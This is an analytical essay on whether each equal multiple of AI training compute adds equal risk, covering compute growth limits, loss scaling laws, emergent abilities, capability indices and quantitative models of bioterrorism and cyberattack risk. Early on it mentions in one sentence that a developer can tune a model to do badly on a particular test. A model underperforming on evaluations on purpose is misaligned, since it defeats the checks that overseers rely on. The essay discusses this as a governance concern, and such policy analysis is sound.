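# Why equal multiples of training compute may not carry equal increments of risk

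## Growth limits on training compute and the assumption of equal steps

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. During training, computers repeatedly run data through the model, compare its output with the right answer and slightly adjust the model's internal numbers. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. People easily confuse this total with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. A law-journal article, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, likens compute to the distance a car has travelled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at its rated speed. Ten thousand of them would need about a year to reach 10²⁶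 FLOP.

Training compute figures are so large that they are easier to handle as ratios. A compute multiple is the ratio of one training run's compute to another's. A tenfold multiple is one order of magnitude, and half an order of magnitude is a factor of about 3.2, the square root of ten.

Governments have already used fixed thresholds of training compute to trigger testing and paperwork. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump later revoked, required reports above 10²⁶. A growth limit instead caps the largest training run anyone may carry out and raises the cap by a set factor each year, called the growth allowance. If the allowance is constant, the cap takes as long to rise from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP as from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷, but the two steps may not be equally dangerous.

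Regulators use compute mainly because they can estimate it before a model exists, whereas capability tests need a model to test. Developers plan expensive runs in detail, and Heim and Koessler point out that the planned design and the amount of data are enough to estimate the total. A company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing how the model works. A developer using a given set of algorithms also cannot cut compute without giving up capability, but it can tune a model to do badly on a particular test. Still, Heim and Koessler recommend compute only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and say that it should generally not determine which safety measures a developer must take. A growth limit relies on compute much more heavily, since the FLOP count alone is enough to forbid a run.

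### The 0.2 target

*The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, a 2023 forum post, proposed the simplest form of constant allowance, in which training runs would grow by no more than 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year until 2050. Since 10^0.2 is about 1.58, this would allow growth of 58% a year, which doubles compute roughly every 18 months and multiplies it by 100 every ten years. Runs were then growing by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of 100,000 in ten years. The post fixed the starting point at 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022 so that nobody could get a looser limit by prolonging negotiations. It calculated that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released weeks earlier, would have had to wait until March 2029.

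Growth has since been faster than the trend the post wanted to slow. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, which is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months. One year of that growth would use up three and a half years of the post's allowance of 0.2 orders a year. According to New York Times figures cited in Parekh's *AI* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10²⁷ operations to train. The post's ceiling for 2026 is 6.3 × 10²⁴, about 160 times lower, and it would not reach 10²⁷ until 2037. Growth may slow even without a rule. Longer training runs supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, and Epoch AI expects that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer.

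The post deliberately gave no single justification for 0.2, so that people with different reasons could unite behind one number, as they had behind the 2°C climate target. It noted that 0.2 orders of magnitude a year was the growth rate before AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom, and that an economy needs five to ten years to absorb something like ChatGPT. Neither point has much to do with how danger varies with model size.

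One reader granted that delaying GPT-4 to 2029 would be a good level of slowdown, but asked what the case was for a fixed exponential increase at all. The reader suggested some possible motives, such as relieving pressure in the industry, getting advanced AI within our lifetimes, and seeming reasonable to policymakers. The reader added that climate targets don't include a fixed temperature rise per decade, and would have preferred a halt until understanding had made some measurable progress. The reply was that the target amounted to a moratorium until 2029 anyway. That is true, but it doesn't justify a fixed exponential increase.

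Another commenter came closer to an answer, arguing that the limit should rise a little faster than Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years. If the limit grows more slowly than chips improve, it leaves a widening overhang of unused capability that someone could quickly release by breaking the rule. Moore's law equals 0.15 orders of magnitude a year, so a limit that grows by 0.2 is fast enough. This is a decent reason for some exponential rate, but it concerns how long the limit would hold, and it would apply equally if all the risk came from a single doubling of compute.

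### What counts as growth

Better algorithms and data let a developer reach the same performance with fewer operations. Effective compute corrects for this by measuring how much training compute a developer would have needed to do equally well with older methods. Equal values should mean roughly equal capability, whatever the year. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against relying on effective compute for now. The result depends on which measure of performance one picks, and an outsider would need company secrets to check it.

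The effect of a growth limit depends heavily on whether it covers raw or effective compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites an estimate that better algorithms for language models are worth a doubling of training compute every nine months, or 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. If the limit of 0.2 orders a year covers only raw operations, effective compute can still grow by 0.6 orders, or fourfold, each year. That is faster than raw compute was growing when the post called for a slowdown. If the limit covers effective compute, algorithmic progress alone is twice the allowed 0.2 orders, and the raw compute of the largest run would have to shrink by 37% every year. The post's suggested measure is closer to the second version, since it scales a model's FLOP count up for any major algorithmic innovation. But the measure isn't part of the target itself, which deliberately leaves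 the unit open.

Recent models show that raw compute counts can be a poor guide to capability. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, and many took far less (reported in 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). That is less than a tenth of the figure for GPT-6 Astra. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) called this really bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied in a comment that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more, which seems right, and that what matters is the compute at which the more dangerous capabilities appear.

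### The straight line

Let C be the compute of the largest training run, measured as effective compute to give the rule its best chance. Let R(C) be the probability of severe harm that society takes on by letting runs grow to that size. A rule that treats all equal multiples alike gets the risk right only if multiplying C by some factor k always adds the same amount to R, wherever one starts. A straight line in the logarithm of C has this property:

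R(C) = a + b · log₁₀ C, so that R(kC) − R(C) = b · log₁₀ k.

If risk R is a straight line in the logarithm of training compute C, multiplying compute by k adds the same amount of risk whatever the starting C. Conversely, if the added risk depends only on k, for every k, and R never falls as C grows, then R must be a straight line in log C.

Risk cannot rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute over the whole range. A probability cannot go below zero or above one, and a model trained on 10¹⁵ FLOP poses no threat, so the curve must start out flat and bend upwards somewhere. For a growth limit, the question is whether the curve is close to straight over the few orders of magnitude that the limit would govern.

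There is a respectable argument for treating equal multiples of training compute as equal increments of risk when nobody knows where the risk rises. Suppose that risk jumps by five percentage points at one unknown size between 10²⁶ and 10³¹ FLOP, and that the jump is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range on a logarithmic scale. The expected increase in risk is then one point for each of the five tenfold steps, even though the actual increase happens all at once, so a constant allowance per step is sensible. Any evidence about where the jump lies makes the steps unequal again. Progress also changes the estimate. If runs reach 10²⁸ FLOP and the jump has visibly not happened, it must lie in one of the three remaining steps, each of which now carries an expected 1.7 points.

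### Level, increment and risk per year

Arguments about growth limits often slide between three quantities. The level of risk is the height of the curve at the present size of model. The risk increment is the probability that one further multiple adds. The risk per year is the increment multiplied by the number of such multiples that developers get through in a year. Here is an invented case in which risk rises slowly except between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP:

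| Stretch of the curve | Added risk per tenfold | Added per year at 0.2 orders | Added per year at 0.7 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ | 0.1 points | 0.02 points | 0.07 points |
| 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ | 5 points | 1 point | 3.5 points |

The slower pace cuts the risk added per year by the same factor on both stretches, but the steep stretch at the slow pace still adds about fourteen times as much risk per year as the flat stretch at full speed. The level of risk is low just below 10²⁶, where the next increment is large, and high just above 10²⁷, where the next increment is small. Someone who looks only at the level will therefore want to slow growth most after the steep stretch has passed.

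The steep part of the curve also adds five points of risk in total at either growth rate. Slower growth spreads that risk over more years, but it lowers the total only if people use the time to reduce the risk at a given level of compute, with better safeguards or defences.

Safety standards elsewhere do not all use the same quantity. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, define risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. (R holds the severity fixed and tracks the likelihood.) They cite a yearly rate from the British nuclear regulator, which treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant per year. For AI they use an increment, imagining a company that accepts a 0.01% increase in the chance that someone acquires a biological weapon with a system's help.

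A yearly rate also brings in a factor that R leaves out. Some danger comes from scaling up, as when a developer trains a model of unprecedented size and does not know what it will do. Other danger depends on how many models are available and for how long, because a model that stays available gives would-be attackers another chance every year. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) counted two publicly available models above 10²⁶ FLOP in April 2025 and forecast between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028. A growth limit restricts the size of the largest training run but does little to limit the number of models below that size.

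### Where the line might bend

The main reason to expect equal multiples of training compute to add unequal amounts of risk is that some harms need a minimum level of ability. A dangerous-capability threshold is a level at which a particular severe harm becomes feasible or much more likely. Three of these thresholds matter most for growth limits. In biology, the threshold is the point where a model gives untrained people as much help in making a weapon as an expert could. In cyber offence, it is the point where a model can find and exploit weaknesses in well-defended systems with little human skill involved. The third threshold is for automated AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the making of a frontier model into engineering and research, and AI reaches the threshold when it can do both well enough to speed up the development of its successors.

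Training compute is linked to risk only indirectly. Heim and Koessler describe compute as correlating with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. Loss measures how badly a model predicts data such as text, so lower is better. Limits on loss itself have recently come under consideration, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) weighs the merits and faults of loss as a measure. Loss falls predictably as compute increases, but the effect of a given fall in loss on a particular ability is less predictable. Heim and Koessler mention tasks on which models got worse with scale before they got better, and others on which they seemed to improve suddenly. Training after the initial text-prediction stage further weakens the link between compute and capability. OpenAI's GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 with less training compute because, as Epoch AI explains,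 the company had focused on that later training.

The last link depends on factors besides the model, such as how many people want to do harm, whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and how well institutions cope. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds the developer's safeguards, which partly determine whether anyone can use a capable model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Because compute is linked to risk through three imperfect correlations, Heim and Koessler conclude that it is a very crude proxy for risk.

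Compute is a crude measure of risk, since two models with the same compute can differ widely in risk. Curvature is a separate problem that concerns average risk, and it could defeat the equal-steps assumption even if compute predicted risk perfectly. The slope of R along the whole chain is the product of the slopes of its links, so for R to be straight in log C, each link must be straight or the bends must happen to cancel. One steep stretch in any link makes a particular doubling more dangerous than the one before it, unless another link flattens out at the same place.

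## From more training compute to more capability

Extra training compute first lowers a model's loss. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every position it gives each possible next token a probability. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes how to calculate the loss by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results over a test text. A model that typically gives the right token a 40% chance has a loss of about 0.92, and one that typically gives it a 50% chance has a loss of about 0.69. The loss, also called log-perplexity, measures only prediction, and a model may be good at predicting the next token of a computer program without being able to repair the program.

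### The power law for loss

Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and colleagues reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that loss falls with training compute along a power law, and that some of their trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. A common form of the law is

L(C) = E + A · C^(−α).

L is the loss and C is the compute of the pretraining run, the stage in which the model learns to predict text. E is the loss that would remain however large the run, since nobody can predict text perfectly. A and α are positive constants that developers estimate from smaller runs. The part of the loss that more compute can still remove, L − E, is the reducible loss. Multiplying compute by k gives

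L(kC) − E = A · (kC)^(−α) = k^(−α) · (L(C) − E).

So each equal multiple of compute cuts the reducible loss by the same proportion, whatever the starting point. If α is 0.15, doubling compute removes about 10% of the reducible loss and a tenfold increase removes about 29%. A reducible loss of 1.00 falls to 0.71, 0.50, 0.35 and 0.25 over four tenfold increases. The absolute reduction gets smaller with each step, from 0.29 to 0.21, 0.15 and 0.10.

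If danger tracked the fall in loss, each later tenfold increase in compute would add less danger than the one before, and a rule allowing the same growth multiple at every scale would be too strict at the largest scales. The formula relating compute to loss has no jumps, so any jump in danger as compute grows must come from how loss translates into ability or how ability translates into harm.

The formula assumes a fixed training method. A better method raises effective compute, so it lowers the whole curve without changing its shape. Patel and Han (2026) measured such shifts in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* by training small models with publicly known recipes and data collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. At a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data was worth 12 times as much compute and the newer model recipes 3.7 times. The two gains were mostly independent,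 so their combined factor was about 44. It is unclear how far this carries over to frontier runs, which are at least ten million times larger. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less for big models, which have capacity to spare. They also had to compare the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses are not comparable between models trained on different data.

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Particular abilities are harder to forecast. When OpenAI published its models' losses in November 2026, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the remark.

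### How one ability can rise steeply

Suppose that a model's general ability grows by the same amount with every tenfold increase in compute. Its chance of solving one particular task still cannot follow a straight line for long, because a probability has to stay between zero and one. A logistic curve, which is S-shaped, is the usual choice for such cases:

p(C) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s · (log₁₀ C − m))).

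Here m marks the compute at which the model succeeds half the time, and s is the steepness per tenfold increase. With s = 3, an invented value, the chance of success develops like this:

| Compute relative to the halfway point | Chance of success | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | 0.002 | |
| One tenth | 0.047 | 0.045 |
| Equal | 0.500 | 0.453 |
| Ten times | 0.953 | 0.453 |
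| One hundred times | 0.998 | 0.045 |

All four steps multiply compute by ten, but the middle two add ten times as much as the outer two. The contrast is greater for smaller steps. Under a limit of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, the year that straddles the halfway point adds about 15 percentage points, while a year that starts at one hundredth of that compute adds 0.2. A gentler slope makes the contrast much weaker. With s = 1, the middle tenfold steps add only about one and a half times as much as the outer ones, and a constant allowance would be a tolerable approximation. The case against equal steps therefore depends on how steep the curves for dangerous abilities are, which the formula does not determine.

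The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. With s = 3, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds by about 20, so the logarithm of the odds rises evenly, in a straight line. But risk depends on the probability of success, which in the table goes from 5% to 95% in two tenfold steps. Someone who sees only the straight line may conclude that no tenfold increase matters more than another.

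Averages can hide steep stretches too. If the halfway points of a benchmark's many tasks are spread evenly over ten orders of magnitude of compute, then in the middle of that range the average score climbs by about ten points per tenfold increase, in nearly a straight line, even though the score on each task climbs steeply. A smooth benchmark average is therefore weak evidence that a particular ability will arrive smoothly. If a severe harm needs only a few abilities, the average over hundreds of others is little help in predicting when those few will arrive.

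### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers debated this in 2022 and 2023, when models were much weaker. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. One example was arithmetic. GPT-3 models scored near zero on three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, when their scores rose sharply. Scores for Google's LaMDA models did the same at about 10²³ FLOP.

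*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that the jumps often came from the scoring. Arithmetic tests usually give credit only if the whole answer is right. If a model gets each of ten symbols right with probability q, independently, it gets the whole answer right with probability q¹⁰. As q rises evenly from 0.6 to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the score goes from 0.6% to 3%, 11% and 35%. When Schaeffer and colleagues counted wrong symbols instead, the sudden improvement in GPT-3's arithmetic became gradual. Larger tests also showed that the small models were already doing slightly better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both of which make gradual progress look sudden.

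This was a good reason to doubt that models suddenly acquire new skills, but it is less reassuring for a growth limit. Nobody disputed that the chance of a fully correct answer had risen steeply, and for some purposes a half-correct answer is useless. Whether partial credit or full marks is the better measure depends on what people need the answer for. The 2023 paper helps developers predict a jump, though it doesn't make the jump any smaller. If partial credit rises steadily while full marks stay at zero, a developer can expect full marks to rise steeply later.

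Later work has tried to forecast scores directly. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods for predicting AI agents' benchmark scores, testing them on past results. Some methods predict the score straight from compute or release date. Others first predict a measure of general ability, such as the main common factor in a model's results across many benchmarks or a rating based on human preferences between answers, and then use that measure to predict the score.

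Going through general ability makes sense if each task follows an S-curve, but the curve for a given task is hard to locate before any model succeeds at it. If two tasks have the slope of 3 used above and halfway points at 10²⁷ and 10²⁸ FLOP, a model trained on 10²⁵ FLOP would succeed at the easier one about once in 400 attempts and at the harder one about once in 8,000. In a test with 200 attempts at each, it would most likely fail every time at both, and the tester would be unsure of the halfway point by a factor of ten or more.

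### OpenAI's loss data and the break in 2026

For years outsiders knew little about how loss was changing at the leading companies. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss record. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that most of the intelligence in modern AI comes from training a predictor on a huge amount of data, and proposed loss as a shared measure that could inform safety standards. The record covers the base models (the models after pretraining) behind 13 systems since GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested them all on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data.

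The chart is nearly flat for a long time. As Don't Worry About the Vase points out, GPT-5.2 predicted the code little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3, and the chart shows a very large drop in loss by GPT-6.2 Astra. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) puts the break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio is rough because there are so few models, and METR now gives a range of four to ten depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

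This looks like exactly the kind of jump that the power law rules out. But the horizontal axis of OpenAI's chart is time, and Raschka, who welcomed the data, said he would love to see the same plot against training compute. If α and E stay fixed, the power law implies

yearly fall in loss = α · (L − E) · (yearly growth of ln C).

Because the reducible loss L − E shrinks as models improve, the logarithm of effective compute must grow at least seven times as fast for loss to fall seven times as fast. Frontier training runs have been growing by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, and better algorithms add an estimated 0.4. If the effective compute behind OpenAI's base models had grown by only 0.15 orders of magnitude a year before 2026 and by the combined 1.1 after that, loss would have started falling about seven times as fast with no change in the scaling law. A long period of slow growth followed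 by ordinary growth could therefore produce the break, though these rates are illustrative because OpenAI has not published the real ones.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a forum reply to METR, proposed a similar explanation. It said that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research bearing fruit at once. OpenAI also had computing capacity that its earlier pretraining runs had not used. Five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, and the biggest training runs take three or four, so OpenAI had time to scale up at least once more. gw considered this the leading explanation, though not a certain one, and thought METR should have included it.

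Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December, gives this account some support. Techkoll reports that METR found Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was flat. A large part of OpenAI's break may therefore be catching up after a stall specific to that company. This would not explain the smaller acceleration at Anthropic, which could come from faster growth in compute or from AI tools speeding up the research.

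Measurement could also explain some of the break. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the chart's shape is an artefact. It considers this possible but unlikely, though OpenAI concedes that the test sample is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the newer one has a larger vocabulary. Longer tokens are harder to predict one at a time, so without a correction the newer models would look worse than they are. That could hide some progress before 2026, but the change came too early to cause the later drop by itself. The choice of test text also matters, because a base model trained on more code would predict OpenAI's code better even if it had improved at nothing else. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training data as one of the things developers adjust.

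### Equal loss, unequal capability

Low loss is only part of what makes a model capable. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is trained to repeat the behavior that scored well. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, learn this way to work through a problem at length before they answer. Developers measure loss on the base model, so it doesn't reflect what this later training adds.

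Kaplan's essay compares loss with a capability index, which is one score that combines results on many benchmarks. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary of the essay, gives these values for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also reports these scores for GPT-4o and o3, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. The scores are labeled AECI, apparently a variant of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so they may not be directly comparable with ordinary ECI values. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern. By oaoage's figures, they had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

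From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss in the table but scored 12 points below o3. It scored 10 points above GPT-4o, which is also not a reasoning model. This suggests that loss is a useful guide to the score only among models with similar later training. Four models is a small sample, but a 22-point gap at nearly equal loss is hard to dismiss as noise.

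None of this shows that o3 got its extra ability without extra compute. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, which a limit on total training compute would include. But no training limit covers the compute a model uses after training, when someone runs it and lets it produce a long chain of reasoning. A reasoning model can turn more of this compute into better answers.

Progress also sped up at different times on the index and the loss. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, but OpenAI's loss was almost flat at the time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. Reasoning models brought a one-off improvement and then progressed two to three times as fast as other models. The exception was an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark that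 gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Abilities that are harder to check may have improved more slowly.

In early 2026 the mismatch reversed. Loss began to fall much faster, without a matching break in the ECI or in METR's own capability index. METR researchers offered a possible explanation in a short note on 5 December. As Techkoll describes it, they think models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, the text a model writes while working on a problem. Getting better at this can raise benchmark scores even when loss barely changes. OpenAI's models have differed over the years in the balance between this skill and base model quality, and both indices let models write as much or as little as needed.

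METR's idea fits the comparison of GPT-4o with o3 well. It is less convincing for 2026, because the index can stay on its old trend only if gains from longer reasoning slowed at about the time loss began to fall faster. That may have happened, for instance if OpenAI moved people and chips back to pretraining, but it would be a convenient coincidence. METR presents the idea as a hypothesis in a research note, which gets less review than its full reports. The drop in loss on OpenAI's code may also overstate the improvement in general ability.

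A break in the combined trend can also hide differences between companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), nostalgebraist split the ECI record by developer and found that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's scores did not accelerate until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. Many people attribute Anthropic's acceleration to coding agents that help with AI development, but nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic was making the same shift to large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI had made earlier. If so, each company sped up once when it adopted a new method, and we can infer little about any particular level of compute from the date of the break.

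### What a point on a capability index means

It would be convenient if one could replace log compute with an index score and then require equal steps of that. Indices like the ECI rest on a model from educational testing called item response theory. Epoch AI gives the formula for a mathematics index that it built in this way:

probability of a correct answer = σ(a · (θ − b)).

θ is the ability of the AI model, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. σ is the logistic function, the same S-curve as before. A computer finds the values of θ, a and b that best fit a large table of results. Epoch AI then stretches and shifts the ability scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet lands on 130 and GPT-5 on 150, to match the ECI.

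Within the statistical model, a difference of ten points therefore multiplies the odds of a correct answer to any one question by a fixed factor, wherever on the index those ten points fall. If the factor is nine, an AI model with a 1% chance of solving the question moves to 8%, one with 10% moves to 50%, and one with 90% moves to 99%. With that factor, equal ten-point steps on the index can raise the chance of success on a specific task by anywhere from almost nothing to 50 percentage points, as in the move from 25% to 75%.

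Ratios of scores mean nothing. Epoch AI chose the scores of 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5, so they don't show that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. Epoch AI earlier put the yearly improvement of frontier models at about 0.6 units and now puts it at 15 points, but these figures use different scales and don't imply a change of pace. The spacing between models is less arbitrary, but it depends on the assumption that every benchmark follows a logistic curve. A different S-shaped curve might fit the results about as well and put some models closer together and others further apart. The spacing also depends on which benchmarks people have built, and most of those test things that are easy to score.

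METR's time horizon seems more concrete because its unit is time. It is the length of software task, measured by how long a human takes, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-examined it using results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI, while outside that range difficulty rose almost linearly with the logarithm of human time. A model's horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 minutes with much less improvement than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

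## From more capability to more harm

The harm from misuse of AI depends on how many people attempt something dangerous, how often they succeed and how much damage a success does. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, multiply these factors:

expected yearly harm = attempts × chance of success × damage per success.

Expected harm, the product of the three factors, can curve upwards even if none of them jumps. In an invented example where each tenfold increase in training compute raises every factor by half, expected harm would grow about 3.4-fold each time, since 1.5³ is about 3.4. One unit of harm would become 3.4, then 11, then 38, so the third tenfold increase would add about eleven times as much harm as the first. Each increase would add more harm than the last, but there would be no threshold where the danger begins, because that would require a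 steeper rise.

### Many steps that must all succeed

A network intrusion or a biological weapon takes a long series of steps, and a failure at any of them can end the attempt. As with the symbols of an arithmetic answer, n independent steps that each succeed with probability p all succeed with probability pⁿ. Take 30 steps as an illustration. A reliability of 0.90 per step gives an overall success rate of 4%, 0.95 gives 21%, and 0.99 gives 74%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to get the length of task that a model completes with probability s:

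H = ln s / ln p.

At even odds (s = 0.5), H is about 7 steps for a per-step reliability of 0.90, 14 for 0.95 and 69 for 0.99. Going from 0.95 to 0.99 is a gain of only four percentage points on a single-step test, but it makes the manageable task about five times as long.

Measured against training compute, the rise may be much less abrupt. Going from 0.95 to 0.99 means cutting errors fivefold, which can take a great deal of compute. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, assume that errors follow the power law for the reducible loss. A task of T steps then succeeds with probability

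exp(−T · A · C^(−α)).

Making T ten times larger shifts this S-curve to higher compute without narrowing it. With α = 0.15, halving the errors takes about 100 times as much compute, and no tenfold increase adds more than 13 percentage points to the success rate. A long chain of steps therefore explains why success stays near zero for so long, but it explains a sudden rise only if errors also fall quickly.

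Errors do seem to have fallen faster than that. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that METR's early results roughly fit a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need for the task. Doubling a task's length then squares the success rate, and the improvement in METR's time horizons means the failure rate per minute halved every seven months. The estimates for raw compute and algorithms sum to 1.1 orders of magnitude of effective compute a year. If effective compute grew at that pace, the failure rate halved with every 0.64 orders, and the steepest tenfold step would add 38 percentage points to the success rate. This calculation probably overstates the effect of compute, because some of the progress came from reinforcement learning.

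The steps in a real task are not independent, which can make the curve either gentler or steeper. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (Ord, February 2026) dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate after an analysis by Gus Hamilton showed that agents become less likely to fail the further they get. By Hamilton's fit, an agent that succeeds half the time at one task would succeed 35% of the time at a task twice as long, compared with 25% under the older formula. The steepest tenfold step shrinks to about 23 percentage points.

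But long tasks can also demand skills that short ones don't. In *h1* (2025), a model that solved 87% of single school mathematics problems solved only 7% of chains of four, although the expected rate would be 57% (0.87⁴) if success on each problem were independent. Training on chains of up to three problems more than doubled its success at chains of four. A developer who trains such skills could therefore raise success at long tasks quickly while single-step accuracy barely changes. In results collected by Anterola and colleagues on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, the average progress of Anthropic's models rose from 16 steps to 22 within months, while full completions rose from none in ten attempts to six.

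### A lower bar for skill

AI can also increase the number of people who are able to attempt an attack. Suppose that the relevant skill follows a bell curve among a billion adults and that better models lower the skill needed by one standard deviation at a time:

| Skill needed (standard deviations above the mean) | Share of people able to act | Number of people | Growth over the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
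| 4 | 0.003% | 32,000 | |
| 3 | 0.13% | 1.3 million | 43-fold |
| 2 | 2.3% | 23 million | 17-fold |
| 1 | 16% | 159 million | 7-fold |

The multiples get smaller down the table, but the number of newly capable people grows from 1.3 million to 21 million to 136 million. If danger is proportional to the number of capable people, each equal reduction in the skill needed adds more danger than the one before, until the skill needed falls to that of the average person.

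Newcomers may be less inclined to try, however. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, models epidemics caused by lone attackers or very small groups. The model multiplies estimates of how many people could make a virus, the share of them who would try in a given year, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic and how many people would die. In one scenario, AI enables an additional 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps with planning an attack. Righetti assumes that these people are a fifth as likely to try as someone with a doctorate in laboratory biology. The number of capable people then rises 11-fold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the yearly chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%.

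All these inputs are judgements about events with almost no precedent, and Righetti's 90% range for the higher figure runs from 0.15% to 13%. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records gave a median of 0.1% without the AI and 0.6% with it, so they expected a similar multiple. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a forum post, attributes the rarity of past bioterrorism mostly to a lack of technology, and expects that many people would want to cause a catastrophe if they had the means. If that is right, the number of capable people matters even more than it does in Righetti's model. I would not lean on either view very heavily, since

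 people who lack the means seldom reveal whether they have the motive.

The number of steps in an attack also affects whether the few strong actors or the many weak ones cause more attacks. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) modelled an attack as a chain of steps, where powerful actors have a better chance at each step but are much rarer than weak ones. As an invented example, suppose weak actors are 100 times as numerous as strong ones but a third as likely to succeed at each step. With five steps, a weak actor is 243 times less likely to finish, so strong actors cause most of the attacks. With three steps, a weak actor is only 27 times less likely to finish, so weak actors cause nearly four times as many attacks as strong ones. AI that takes over two of the steps could therefore make weak actors the main source of attacks, and measures aimed at a handful of governments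 would no longer cover most of the risk.

### Overtaking a rival or a defence

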